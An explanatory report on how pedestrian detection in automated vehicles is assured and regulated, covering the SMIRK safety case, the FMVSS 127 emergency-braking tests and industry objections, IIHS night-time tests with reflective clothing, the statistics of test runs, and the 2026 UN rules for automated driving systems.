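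UL 4600 comes from the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories. Its current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that drive without human supervision and was the first to include lorries. The standard requires a safety case built from explicit claims. Its topics include risk analysis, testing and data integrity, according to Underwriters Laboratories (2020). Since its first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), it has contained long lists of prompts that make it harder for a developer to leave out an awkward subject. But UL 4600 sets no pass marks for perception, so an assessor can object that a safety case doesn't justify the car's miss rate but can't cite a required figure that the car has failed to meet.

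### A published safety case

Companies rarely publish a safety case with all its evidence, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents a complete one for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, the simulated braking system with the 7% limit. SMIRK's Swedish developers also released the code and 185 GB of simulated images.

SMIRK brakes for pedestrians on country roads while a human driver remains responsible. Its operational design domain is deliberately limited to clear daytime weather, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. A radar first looks for objects the car would hit within four seconds. For each one, the camera detector YOLOv5 checks whether it is a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then compares the object with the training images and rejects it if it looks too different. If the object passes this check and a few plausibility rules, SMIRK brakes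 with full force.

The argument follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York with six stages and 34 pieces of evidence:

| Stage | What developers argue | Main evidence for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The network's task follows from the car's safety goal | A workshop on hazards |
| Requirements | The limits on the network serve that goal | A formal inspection by the partner organisations |
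| Data | The images suit the requirements | 4,928 simulated encounters with eight human figures, and 100 with geometric shapes |
| Training | The network meets its limits in the developers' own tests | 139,526 images |
| Verification | It also meets them on images kept from the developers | 208,884 images, tested by engineers who had not worked on the network |
| Deployment | The complete braking system works | 38 simulated scenarios, each repeated with small random changes |

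The safety goal is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The requirements therefore limit both missed pedestrians and false alarms. The table shows the results on the verification images.

| Requirement | Limit | Camera detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
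| False alarms per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(The percentages in the first two rows include images without a pedestrian in the total. Counting only images that show one, the miss rate within 50 m is 3.4% with the anomaly detector.)

SMIRK also had to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. The paper concludes that the system met all its requirements.

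For the fourth requirement, that conclusion depends on which limit is used. The written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, but the testers used a limit of 3%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The system with its anomaly detector had more than one miss in 2.3% of sequences, so it passes the test but fails the written requirement.

The misses also came in runs. With the anomaly detector, the system missed about 2% of pedestrians within 80 m. If those misses had been independent, only 0.37% of five-frame sequences would have contained more than one, but the actual share was six times as high.

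### The construction worker

Without the anomaly detector, SMIRK would have exceeded its limit on false alarms. Adding it cut false alarms within 80 m from 330 to 23 but raised misses within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. The developers accepted this because, in their hazard analysis, a driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses but cannot counteract sudden braking for a false alarm. The first part of this reasoning fails for a driverless car, where nobody can brake for the missed pedestrian.

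The verification images contain three human figures: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. According to the published counts, the anomaly detector added 2,762 misses, all within 50 m, and 2,546 of these were images of the construction worker. If the two adults appear equally often within that distance, SMIRK missed him in about 9% of his images there, above the 7% limit. The training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the detector probably rejected him because of his work clothes.

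The paper names children as the most difficult group and shows that SMIRK meets its limits for them. It does not repeat the calculation for the construction worker, although SMIRK is required to detect pedestrians regardless of their appearance.

The 9% figure could understate the effect on the road. Once SMIRK rejects an object as an anomaly, it keeps rejecting that object in every later frame, so a single rejection can prevent braking for the whole encounter.

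The tests of the complete system did not expose this problem. The testers chose 25 pedestrian scenarios out of 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 m and 20 m from the car. The construction worker appears in just four scenarios. If SMIRK failed to brake for him one time in ten, it would still have a 66% chance of passing all four.

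Another gap is that the requirements for the camera detector apply only to objects the radar has already reported, so a person the radar misses doesn't count toward the 7%. In the simulator, every human figure had the same radar signature, so the tests could not show whether radar finds children less reliably than adults.

### Where the limits came from

The limits on position and on consecutive frames go back to Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. They considered a self-driving car approaching a UK pedestrian crossing in daylight. The car must stop if someone is crossing, and from this they derived three requirements for the detector. It must identify pedestrians at or near the crossing when the car is 50 m away, miss them in no more than one of five frames, and place them within 50 cm of their true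 position.

The 50 m is the distance the car needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h on a damp road. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking reduces speed by 20 km/h every second, but that rate (5.6 m/s²) is close to emergency braking and would stop the car in 25 m. Half that rate is much more comfortable and gives exactly 50 m, so the error is probably in the braking rate rather than the distance.

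The limit allows one miss in five frames because the car's computer may be too slow to identify everyone in every frame, and the next stage of the software ignores changes that last a single frame. This reasoning is sensible at 30 frames a second, where one missed frame lasts 0.03 s. SMIRK's developers kept the limit but used 10 frames a second, so one missed frame lasts 0.1 s, during which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 2 m. A limit in seconds would have meant the same thing at both frame rates.

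Gauerhof and colleagues justify the 50 cm only by stating that it leaves a sufficient safety margin. That may be true for a car that stops well before the crossing, but half a metre matters more for a car that passes close to people on the kerb.

Gauerhof and colleagues' own detector was far from good enough, with a log-average miss rate of 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. They could not test the limit on consecutive frames because they had no complete perception system. The public dataset they used, JAAD, contained no British crossings, no people with disabilities and few pedestrians as far away as 50 m. They acknowledge these problems and conclude that the dataset is not sufficient. An average score would not have revealed these gaps, which is a good reason to write requirements before collecting data.

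### Is a 7% limit justified?

SMIRK's developers took their requirement to find 93% of pedestrians from an example in the AMLAS guide, and they say a 2019 study by Henriksson and colleagues inspired the 7% limit. The 7% does not come from Gauerhof and colleagues, and neither figure is derived from a crash rate.

At 70 km/h, a pedestrian four seconds ahead is 78 m away, and SMIRK needs about 41 m to stop on a dry road. That leaves it about 19 images to detect the pedestrian. If misses were independent, a detector with a 7% miss rate would miss the pedestrian in five consecutive images only once in 600,000 times, so the limit would be stricter than necessary. But if the detector missed the same 7% of people in every image, SMIRK would fail to brake for one person in 14. Both detectors would meet the limit, so meeting it is very weak evidence of safety.

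The limit on five-frame sequences is more informative. If the detector never reports a person, every sequence of that person fails, so a limit of 1% allows the detector to miss roughly one person in 100 entirely. This may be acceptable for a driver assistance system, because a driver whose car fails to brake is no worse off than in a car without the system, unless having it has made the driver less attentive.

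For a driverless car it would be far too lenient. Suppose the car meets a pedestrian on a collision course once every ten hours and is allowed to hit at most one per million hours. It can then fail to brake in at most one encounter in 100,000, which is a thousand times stricter. The 7% is useful as a minimum standard for choosing a network, but SMIRK's safety case does not justify it as a safety limit, so it does not belong in the requirements for an automated driving system.

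### Limits that developers know they can meet

Critics could object that developers choose limits they can reach, such as the 7%. SMIRK's developers confirmed the 93% in a feasibility study before the final tests. Their detector alone missed 0.18% of pedestrians within 50 m, about a fortieth of the limit. Adding an anomaly detector increased the misses eighteenfold, which was still within the limit.

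This practice can be defended on the grounds that engineers need targets a system can reach, and only early experiments can show what is possible. ISO 21448 also accepts criteria based on what is reasonably practicable. But a developer who relies on such a criterion has to show that reducing misses further would cost too much for the safety it brings, and meeting a loose limit does not show that. An assessor can ask for the limit that follows from the acceptable crash rate and, separately, for the best result in the feasibility study. If the detector can do much better than the limit, the developer should explain why the limit isn't tighter.

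### Looking for evidence of safety

People who argue that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. A well-known example of this confirmation bias is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

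Separate engineers tested SMIRK's network on images that its developers had never used, and AMLAS requires a log of errors. SMIRK's log includes distant children, partly hidden people and the anomaly detector's poor performance at close range. It omits the construction worker, who accounts for most of the misses within 50 m, but anyone can find him in the published tables. This is a strong reason to publish safety cases, or at least to give assessors all the counts and not only the summary.

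Formal logic can expose a different kind of gap. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, examined a camera detector whose boxes sometimes failed to cover the whole pedestrian. As a remedy, they enlarged every box by the largest factor that any training image required, which in their example was 1.9 in width and 1.2 in height. The safety argument had two premises:

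1. On the training images, the enlarged boxes always cover the labelled boxes.
2. The detector behaves on the road as it does on the training images.

When Cheng and colleagues translated the argument into formulas, a theorem-proving program could not derive the apparent conclusion that the enlarged boxes always cover pedestrians on the road. The argument lacked a premise that the labelled boxes cover the actual pedestrians, and the rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. Some methods for combining evidence would still have assigned the original argument 100% confidence if both its premises had been certain.

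Even a valid proof depends on its premises. Most reviewers would readily accept the missing rule, but the premise about labels is a real gap because annotators make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues call the second premise an extremely strong assumption, and no test can establish it. Enlarging boxes also does nothing for a pedestrian who has no box. Logic can show an assessor which assumptions need evidence, but it cannot supply that evidence.

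### Defining a pedestrian

Engineers use neural networks to detect pedestrians because nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like, and for the same reason nobody can write a complete requirement for detecting them. Gauerhof and colleagues called for images of a "sufficient range" of pedestrians. SMIRK's developers found "sufficient" too vague and required images of every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain. This was possible only because the simulator's catalogue had just eight human figures. All the children in it were boys, and the requirements excluded anyone sitting or lying on the road.

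Developers of real cars can list properties that a definition must cover, such as age, clothing, posture, walking aids and how much of the person is visible, and set a separate limit for each. They can add to the list whenever their cars encounter someone it doesn't cover. The list will never be complete, so what the car does with an unfamiliar object matters at least as much. SMIRK doesn't brake for objects that look unlike its training images, so it could miss any pedestrian the definition leaves out. For a driverless car, the safer rule is to slow down for any solid object in its path and use the object's class only to predict where it will go. This would have protected the construction worker, but the car would also brake more often for harmless objects.

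### Driving models that output no boxes

If a driving model plans its path directly from sensor data and outputs no bounding boxes, an assessor cannot ask for its recall, its position error or its misses in five consecutive frames. The car must still stop for someone at a crossing, and Gauerhof and colleagues note that this duty applies whether or not the car uses machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 is also not limited to particular AI methods.

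The assessor can therefore ask the developer to define a miss by what the car does. For example, the car fails an encounter if it has not begun to respond by the last point at which it could stop before reaching the pedestrian. At 50 km/h on a dry road, that point is about 23 m away. The developer can count these failures for children, people in the dark and partly hidden people, and the zero-failure bound applies to them as it does to missed boxes.

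A model trained on human driving may also have learned to brake for crosswalk markings or the brake lights of the car ahead, in which case it would pass many tests without detecting a pedestrian. The assessor can ask for pairs of simulated scenes that are identical except for the pedestrian. If the planned path is the same in both, the model has not responded to the pedestrian. The assessor can also ask for scenes that keep the pedestrian but remove the markings and the other car, to see whether the model still brakes. These comparisons resemble planning KL-divergence, but they change the scene itself instead of a list of detected objects.

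Some models, such as SparseDrive, produce boxes as a by-product. These help engineers investigate a failure, but they are weaker evidence than the boxes of an ordinary detector. The planned path may depend on other signals inside the network, so neither a correct box nor a missing one proves whether the pedestrian affected the path. A developer who wants to use the boxes as evidence should show how often a missing box coincides with a failure to brake.

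Another option is a separate detector with its own emergency brake. It reports boxes or occupied space, so engineers can set a limit on its misses and test it in the usual way. The safety case can then rely partly on this system. But if both systems use the same cameras, the developer has to measure how often they miss the same people. Also, an emergency brake that acts only at the last moment can't replace the early, gentle slowing that prevents most conflicts.

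Updates to a single network are harder to assess than updates to a car with separate modules. When a developer changes only the planner in a modular car, earlier measurements of the detector remain valid. Retraining a single network can change its response to any scene, including scenes unrelated to the reason for the update. The assessor should therefore require the developer to repeat the full set of test encounters after every retraining. Most of these tests have to run in closed-loop simulation, so the developer must also show that the model responds to simulated pedestrians as it does to real ones.

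## Tests with pass marks for pedestrian detection

ISO and UL leave the allowed miss rate to the developer, but some regulators and rating organisations set pass marks. They drive a car towards a dummy on a closed track and check whether the car stops in time. Most of these tests are for automatic emergency braking, a form of driver assistance. They cover the whole system, from sensors to brakes, so a car that detects the dummy late still passes if it stops in time.

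### The US standard for emergency braking

NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) in May 2024. It covers new cars and other vehicles up to 4,536 kg. The official online text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, lists these pedestrian tests:

| Dummy | Movement | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Crosses from the right at 5 km/h | 10 to 60 km/h | Day, dark with low beams, dark with high beams |
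| Adult | Crosses from the left at 8 km/h | 10 to 60 km/h | Day |
| Child | Crosses from behind two parked cars at 5 km/h | 10 to 50 km/h | Day |
| Adult | Stands in the lane, facing away | 10 to 55 km/h | Day, dark with low beams, dark with high beams |
| Adult | Walks along the lane at 5 km/h, away from the car | 10 to 65 km/h | Day, dark with low beams, dark with high beams |

Another daytime test repeats the first crossing, but is timed so that the corner of the car, rather than the middle, would hit the dummy. To pass every test, the car must not touch the dummy. NHTSA can pick any speed in the range, and a single collision is a failure.

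"Dark" means at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon. The other conditions are easy. The track is dry and has excellent grip, there is no rain or fog, and the car never drives towards a low sun. The child dummy is used only in daytime tests, and no dummy is seated, lying down or in a wheelchair.

To pass at the higher speeds, a car has to start braking before the dummy enters its path. At 60 km/h, with braking at 6 m/s², the brakes must take effect 23 m from the dummy, 1.4 seconds before the car would otherwise hit it. The dummy crossing from the right is then still 1.9 m from the middle of the car's path, or about a metre clear of the side of an ordinary car. A real pedestrian at that point might still stop. With braking at 9 m/s², the car could start braking when the dummy was about 0.3 m clear.

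FMVSS 127 also has two tests for false alarms, both at 80 km/h. The car must not brake hard for a steel plate on the road or when driving between two parked cars. Neither test includes a pedestrian who walks up to the kerb and stops, although this is where a system designed to pass the crossing tests is most likely to brake unnecessarily.

### What the car industry objected to

Car makers asked NHTSA to reconsider, and it answered in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The main petitioner was the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group.

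Toyota and Volkswagen wanted to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, arguing that a strict no-contact rule would make cars brake too early and too often. NHTSA refused because hitting a person is unacceptable at any speed. It estimated that allowing contact would cause an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death a year.

NHTSA had no data on how often false alarms would occur under the new rule, so its cost-benefit analysis assumed that they would be as common as they are now. The Alliance showed by simulation that a car might have to react to the hidden child within 0.35 seconds, faster than a human driver behind it could react, but it had no figures on false alarms either. NHTSA put the benefits of the rule at 17 to 21 times the costs, so the benefits would still exceed the costs with some extra rear-end crashes. But the assumption of no increase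 in false alarms is doubtful, because making detectors more sensitive usually produces more of them.

The industry also asked NHTSA to allow several attempts at each test, for instance by requiring five passes in seven runs. The Alliance pointed out that track temperature alone can change the stopping distance by 2.5 to 3 m. NHTSA replied that its older brake standard allows repeat runs because human test drivers vary in how well they brake, whereas in these tests the car brakes itself or a robot presses the pedal. It added that repeat runs on one track would not remove differences between tracks.

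A car that hits the dummy in one run out of five would pass a rule requiring five clean runs out of seven 85% of the time. It would pass a single run 80% of the time, so NHTSA's no-contact rule is only slightly stricter if the regulator tests once. If the car had to avoid contact in all of twelve runs, it would pass only 7% of the time. The Alliance complained that NHTSA could keep testing until a car failed, but the no-contact rule does little to catch such cars without many runs.

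In a third complaint, the industry called it unrealistic to require cars to avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), according to Shepardson (2025) in *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates*. But the standard tests cars without any help from the driver only up to 80 km/h. Above that speed, a robot presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, hard enough that the press alone would slow the car at 0.4 g.

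### When the US standard takes effect

The compliance date is still 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers, but it will probably change. In January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court put the case on hold in February while the new administration reconsidered the rule, and it was still on hold in April 2026 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

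On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking mandate from 2029 to September 2031. The title of its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the 2029 date applies until the agency issues a final rule. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is published, and NHTSA has asked in particular for data on false braking.

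NHTSA has become less optimistic about the technology. In 2024, it argued that cars were improving quickly. One vehicle priced below the market average had passed every pedestrian test in the agency's 2023 research. The share of models that avoided a stationary car in every run at 70 km/h had risen from 10% to 56% in one model year, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Two years later, NHTSA's administrator said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that cars still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

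Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that safety campaigners called the proposal an "unnecessary delay". Nearly all new cars already have automatic braking, so the dispute is about how well it must work. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that the last of 20 manufacturers has fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. NHTSA also decided to add pedestrian braking to its consumer ratings, but postponed this by a year, to model year 2027 (NHTSA, 2025).

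### UN Regulation 152 and the consumer ratings

Outside the United States, many countries apply UN Regulation 152 to emergency braking in cars and vans. Its pedestrian test is narrower than the American ones. A dummy crosses the road at 5 km/h, in daylight and in full view, while the car approaches at up to 60 km/h. The car must avoid the dummy at lower speeds, but may hit it at higher speeds if the car has slowed enough.

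The regulation also allows some failures. Testers run each set-up twice and may repeat it once if the car fails one run. Up to 10% of all pedestrian runs may fail. A car that fails one run in five would still pass any one set-up 90% of the time, although it might exceed the 10% limit across all runs.

Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme, awards points, so a car that does badly gets fewer stars but can still be sold. Its tests use adult and child dummies that cross the road, move along it or enter the path of a turning car, by day and night. Euro NCAP introduced new protocols in January 2026.

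IIHS also rates cars by how much they slow down, averaged over repeated runs. The car drives at 20 and 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road, and at 40 and 60 km/h towards one that stands in the road, facing away. A child dummy runs out from behind parked cars, but only in the daytime tests. The testers repeat the runs with the adult dummy in the dark, using low and high beams.

### A detection range for automated lane keeping

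UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the system does the driving and the human has to take over only on request (Level 3). It applies on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. (The UN's 2026 rules for driverless systems, which the next section covers, go much further.)

The original version limited the speed to 60 km/h and required the system to detect objects at least 46 m ahead. It also required the car to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. A 2022 amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and increased the required detection range. The table compares this range with the stopping distance from the formula in the first section, again assuming a half-second delay.

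| Top speed | Required range | Stopping distance, dry road | Stopping distance, slippery road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 31 m | 55 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 78 m | 142 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 127 m | 235 m |

On a dry road the range is sufficient, with 23 m to spare at 130 km/h. The car covers that margin in about 0.6 seconds, which is enough time for the tracker to confirm an object over a few frames. On a slippery road the range is too short at all three speeds. A car that can detect objects 150 m away would have to slow to about 103 km/h to stop within that distance. The regulation requires systems to compensate when they cannot achieve the range, for example by driving more slowly.

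A detection range also does not measure how often the system misses people within that range. A system could detect one pedestrian at 150 m in a test and miss the next at 50 m.

### In the dark and in reflective clothing

Earlier IIHS research found that cars with pedestrian automatic emergency braking have 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, but that the effect on dark roads is negligible. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness, according to Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*.

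Kidd and Spivey of IIHS tested whether street lighting or more visible clothing would help cars detect pedestrians at night. They drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk. The dummy crossed from either side and wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket over black clothes, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Such strips help human drivers recognise a walking person. The crosswalk was unlit, lit to 10 lux, or lit to the 20 lux recommended in the US.

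They made up to three runs in each of 26 conditions, 167 in all. The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each condition. These are the results with low beams, where 100% means that the car stopped in time:

| Car and lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
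|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, unlit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, unlit | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Subaru stopped in every run except one, which used the reflective strips at 10 lux. High beams helped the Honda and the Mazda when the dummy wore black on an unlit road. With them on, the Honda slowed by 40% and the Mazda by 68%.

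Most cells in the table are based on only a few runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. For instance, the Honda oddly did better with white clothes at 10 lux than at 20. The zeros for the reflective strips are far more convincing, because neither car slowed at any light level. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the systems detected separate bright segments instead of a whole person. They did not test real work clothes, which usually have the strips on fluorescent material, so the results don't establish whether the two cars would brake for a road worker.

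The Honda had an "advanced" night-time rating from the same institute. In the standard IIHS tests, the dummies wear a black shirt and blue trousers.

### How much a few clean runs rule out

If a car passes all n runs, we can rule out any collision rate above 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. The table shows this zero-failure bound for several test programmes, and uses the matching binomial calculation for the result with two failures.

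| Result | Highest collision rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 run, no contact | 95% |
| 3 runs, no contact | 63% |
| 7 runs, no contact | 35% |
| 7 runs, contact in 2 | 66% |
| 12 runs, no contact | 22% |
| 74 runs, no contact | 4% |

Twelve runs would cover every combination of movement and lighting in the FMVSS 127 pedestrian tests once. Testing each combination at speeds 10 km/h apart, plus the top speed, would take 74 runs. A car that passed all 74 could still hit one dummy in 25. The driverless car in the earlier example was allowed to fail to brake in at most one dangerous encounter in 100,000, and showing this on a track would take 300,000 runs without a failure.

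The figures also assume that each run is an independent sample. If the same dummy crosses the same track 74 times, the testers learn only whether the detector recognises that dummy. A detector that never recognises people in long coats could pass every run if the dummy isn't wearing one.

Failures are much more informative than passes. If a car drives into a dummy in clear view on a dry track, there is no doubt about what was there, because the result doesn't depend on an annotator's labels. Track tests are therefore good for ruling out bad systems and for checking that real sensors, software and brakes work together.

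### Tuning to the dummy

Manufacturers know in advance what the test dummies will be like. The US regulations specify them in detail, and most testing organisations use dummies built to shared requirements so that their results are comparable. Kidd and Spivey warn that this may encourage manufacturers to design their software narrowly around the dummies. Even without cheating, engineers who test on the standard dummy every week and fix whatever fails will gradually make the software better at detecting that dummy than at detecting people.

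The SMIRK braking system had a similar weakness in simulation. It met its overall limits but rejected many images of a construction worker. Both results suggest that clothing can greatly affect how a system performs, even when the system has passed its tests.

FMVSS 127 guards against tuning to particular speeds, because the manufacturer doesn't know which speed NHTSA will choose. Testers could also vary the dummy's clothing more, as Kidd and Spivey recommend, and keep the choice secret until the day of the test. They could publish the range of clothes, sizes and postures in advance, as the standard already does for speed, so that manufacturers know what their cars must handle. A few runs per outfit wouldn't be enough to verify a low miss rate, but two or three would have revealed the Honda's and the Mazda's problem with reflective strips.

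## How governments approve driverless vehicles

A few dozen runs on a track cannot verify a low miss rate, so a government that allows driverless cars on its roads has to rely on the company's evidence or take the company's word. Laws differ in how much of that evidence someone outside the company must read.

Suppose a company wants to launch a driverless taxi whose detector finds every pedestrian by day but at night misses one in 1,000 for the whole time they are in view. The driverless car in the earlier example met a pedestrian on a collision course once every ten hours and was allowed to hit at most one per million hours. At the same rate of encounters, this taxi would fail to brake for someone about once every 10,000 hours at night, which is 100 times the allowed rate.

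The company can find this fault fairly easily. A sample of 3,000 independent, correctly labelled pedestrians at night has a 95% chance of containing at least one miss. But the company must measure the miss rate at night separately, because if only 5% of the pedestrians in its test data appear at night, the overall miss rate is one in 20,000.

A government that runs its own tests of the taxi is much less likely to find the fault. Fifty night-time runs, each with a different pedestrian, would have only a 5% chance of revealing it. The approval process will therefore catch the fault only if the law requires the company to count the pedestrians its taxi misses at night and report that count to someone who can refuse approval.

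### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum of vehicle regulators adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (ADS). According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the rules should save manufacturers from having to meet different requirements in every country.

The forum adopted two texts built on the same technical requirements, because countries are parties to two different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an overview on a law firm's blog, explains the difference. UN Regulation No. 185 is for the EU, Japan, South Korea and other countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes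 the United States, China and Canada. Each country in that group decides whether to write it into national law.

No authority can approve a car under the Regulation yet. In its treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the Regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News expected the rules to take effect sooner, within about a month.

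The draft global technical regulation (GTR) covers the detection of people in a single general sentence. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, quotes it as requiring an automated driving system (ADS) to "detect and respond to objects and events" that matter for its driving. The ADS must also avoid causing collisions and try to reduce the severity of any it cannot avoid. Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements, so a detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 at night does not exceed any stated limit.

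An annex lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals. In May 2026, the group Sentient Futures proposed that the rules count animals as road users, according to minutes in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the drafters postponed the question.

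Most of the text concerns how the company manages safety and what evidence it provides:

| Part of the rules | What the company has to do | When it would reveal the night-time misses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run audited safety processes for the system's whole life | If engineers have to check results by condition |
| Testing | Combine simulation, track and road tests, and show that the simulations are credible | If the tests include thousands of varied pedestrians at night |
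| Safety case | Argue from evidence that no unreasonable risk remains | If the assessor asks for the night-time figures |
| Monitoring in service | Investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them | After release |
| Data storage | Record data around certain events | After release, if a miss triggers a recording |

Before release, the approval authority reviews the safety case and audits the company's list of scenarios to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. It can also demand demonstrations or further tests. Pedestrians in the dark are foreseeable, so the taxi company would have to include them. But an auditor could mark "pedestrian at night" as covered after seeing ten successful simulations. To find the fault, the auditor has to ask how many different pedestrians the company tested at night and how many of them the detector missed.

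Road tests before approval could also expose detection failures. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal from SAE International that would require a company to analyse the root cause of any collision in its road tests. If the automated driving system (ADS) had contributed, the company would also have to show how it had dealt with the cause. These requirements would not apply if a test driver braked in time to prevent the collision.

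According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UK told the drafting group in September 2026 that the audit rules had no provisions for assessing some of the Regulation's requirements. The drafters have until January 2029 to propose amendments.

### What a competent and careful driver would see

The UN rules require an automated driving system (ADS) to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver, but they do not specify how often such a driver overlooks a pedestrian at night.

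Draft guidance lets manufacturers decide how to apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Manufacturers should explain their approach and may combine several methods, such as comparison with a reference driver and methods based on driving behaviour. The guidance does not presume that any method is better than the others. A manufacturer that uses data on real drivers must select and interpret the data appropriately. GlobalAutoRegs reports that regulators may adopt the guidance in March 2027.

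The choice of method could decide whether the taxi passes. If the company simulates an attentive driver in each scenario, it counts a failure each time the taxi hits a pedestrian under a street lamp whom that driver would have avoided. A single failure is enough to start an investigation. If the company compares total crash rates, it can offset the pedestrians it hits at night against the rear-end collisions it avoids by day. It would also need far more driving to get a result. An assessor should therefore insist on scenario-by-scenario comparison, at least for pedestrians.

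### A safety case instead of pass marks

In March 2026, Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

One argument for this choice is that the rules must suit very different vehicles, from city taxis to motorway lorries, and countries with different approval systems. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir welcomes rules that favour no particular technology or use. In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), Francois Guichard, secretary of the working party behind the rules, argues that a common framework breaks a deadlock after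 a decade of failed predictions.

The better argument for relying on a safety case is that it can draw on millions of recorded and simulated encounters. Showing that the taxi misses at most one pedestrian in 100,000 would take 300,000 test runs without a miss, which is more than any authority could stage.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the car makers' trade group that also opposed the US braking standard, makes the most detailed criticism of the draft GTR. It objects that nobody can currently measure the human-driver standard. It also objects to the rule that an ADS must not cause collisions, because sensors can be obscured and every car needs some distance to stop. The taxi would break that rule the first time it hit someone it should have seen, but no company can prove in advance that its cars will never do so. In practice, the assessor has to judge whether the remaining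 risk is unreasonable.

The Alliance adds that the draft gives no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, yet its simulation requirements are so detailed that they cover the qualifications of individual staff. It argues that regulating a company's processes does not guarantee any minimum level of safety, and that outside review does not help because the reviewers also rely on judgement. For example, the taxi's maker could employ well-qualified engineers and pass every process audit while the detector still missed one pedestrian in 1,000.

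Mutual recognition makes the lack of a benchmark more serious. If one authority accepts 100 night-time pedestrians as enough evidence and another requires 300,000, a company can apply to the first. Regulators have set up a workshop, running until November 2028, to help countries apply the rules consistently.

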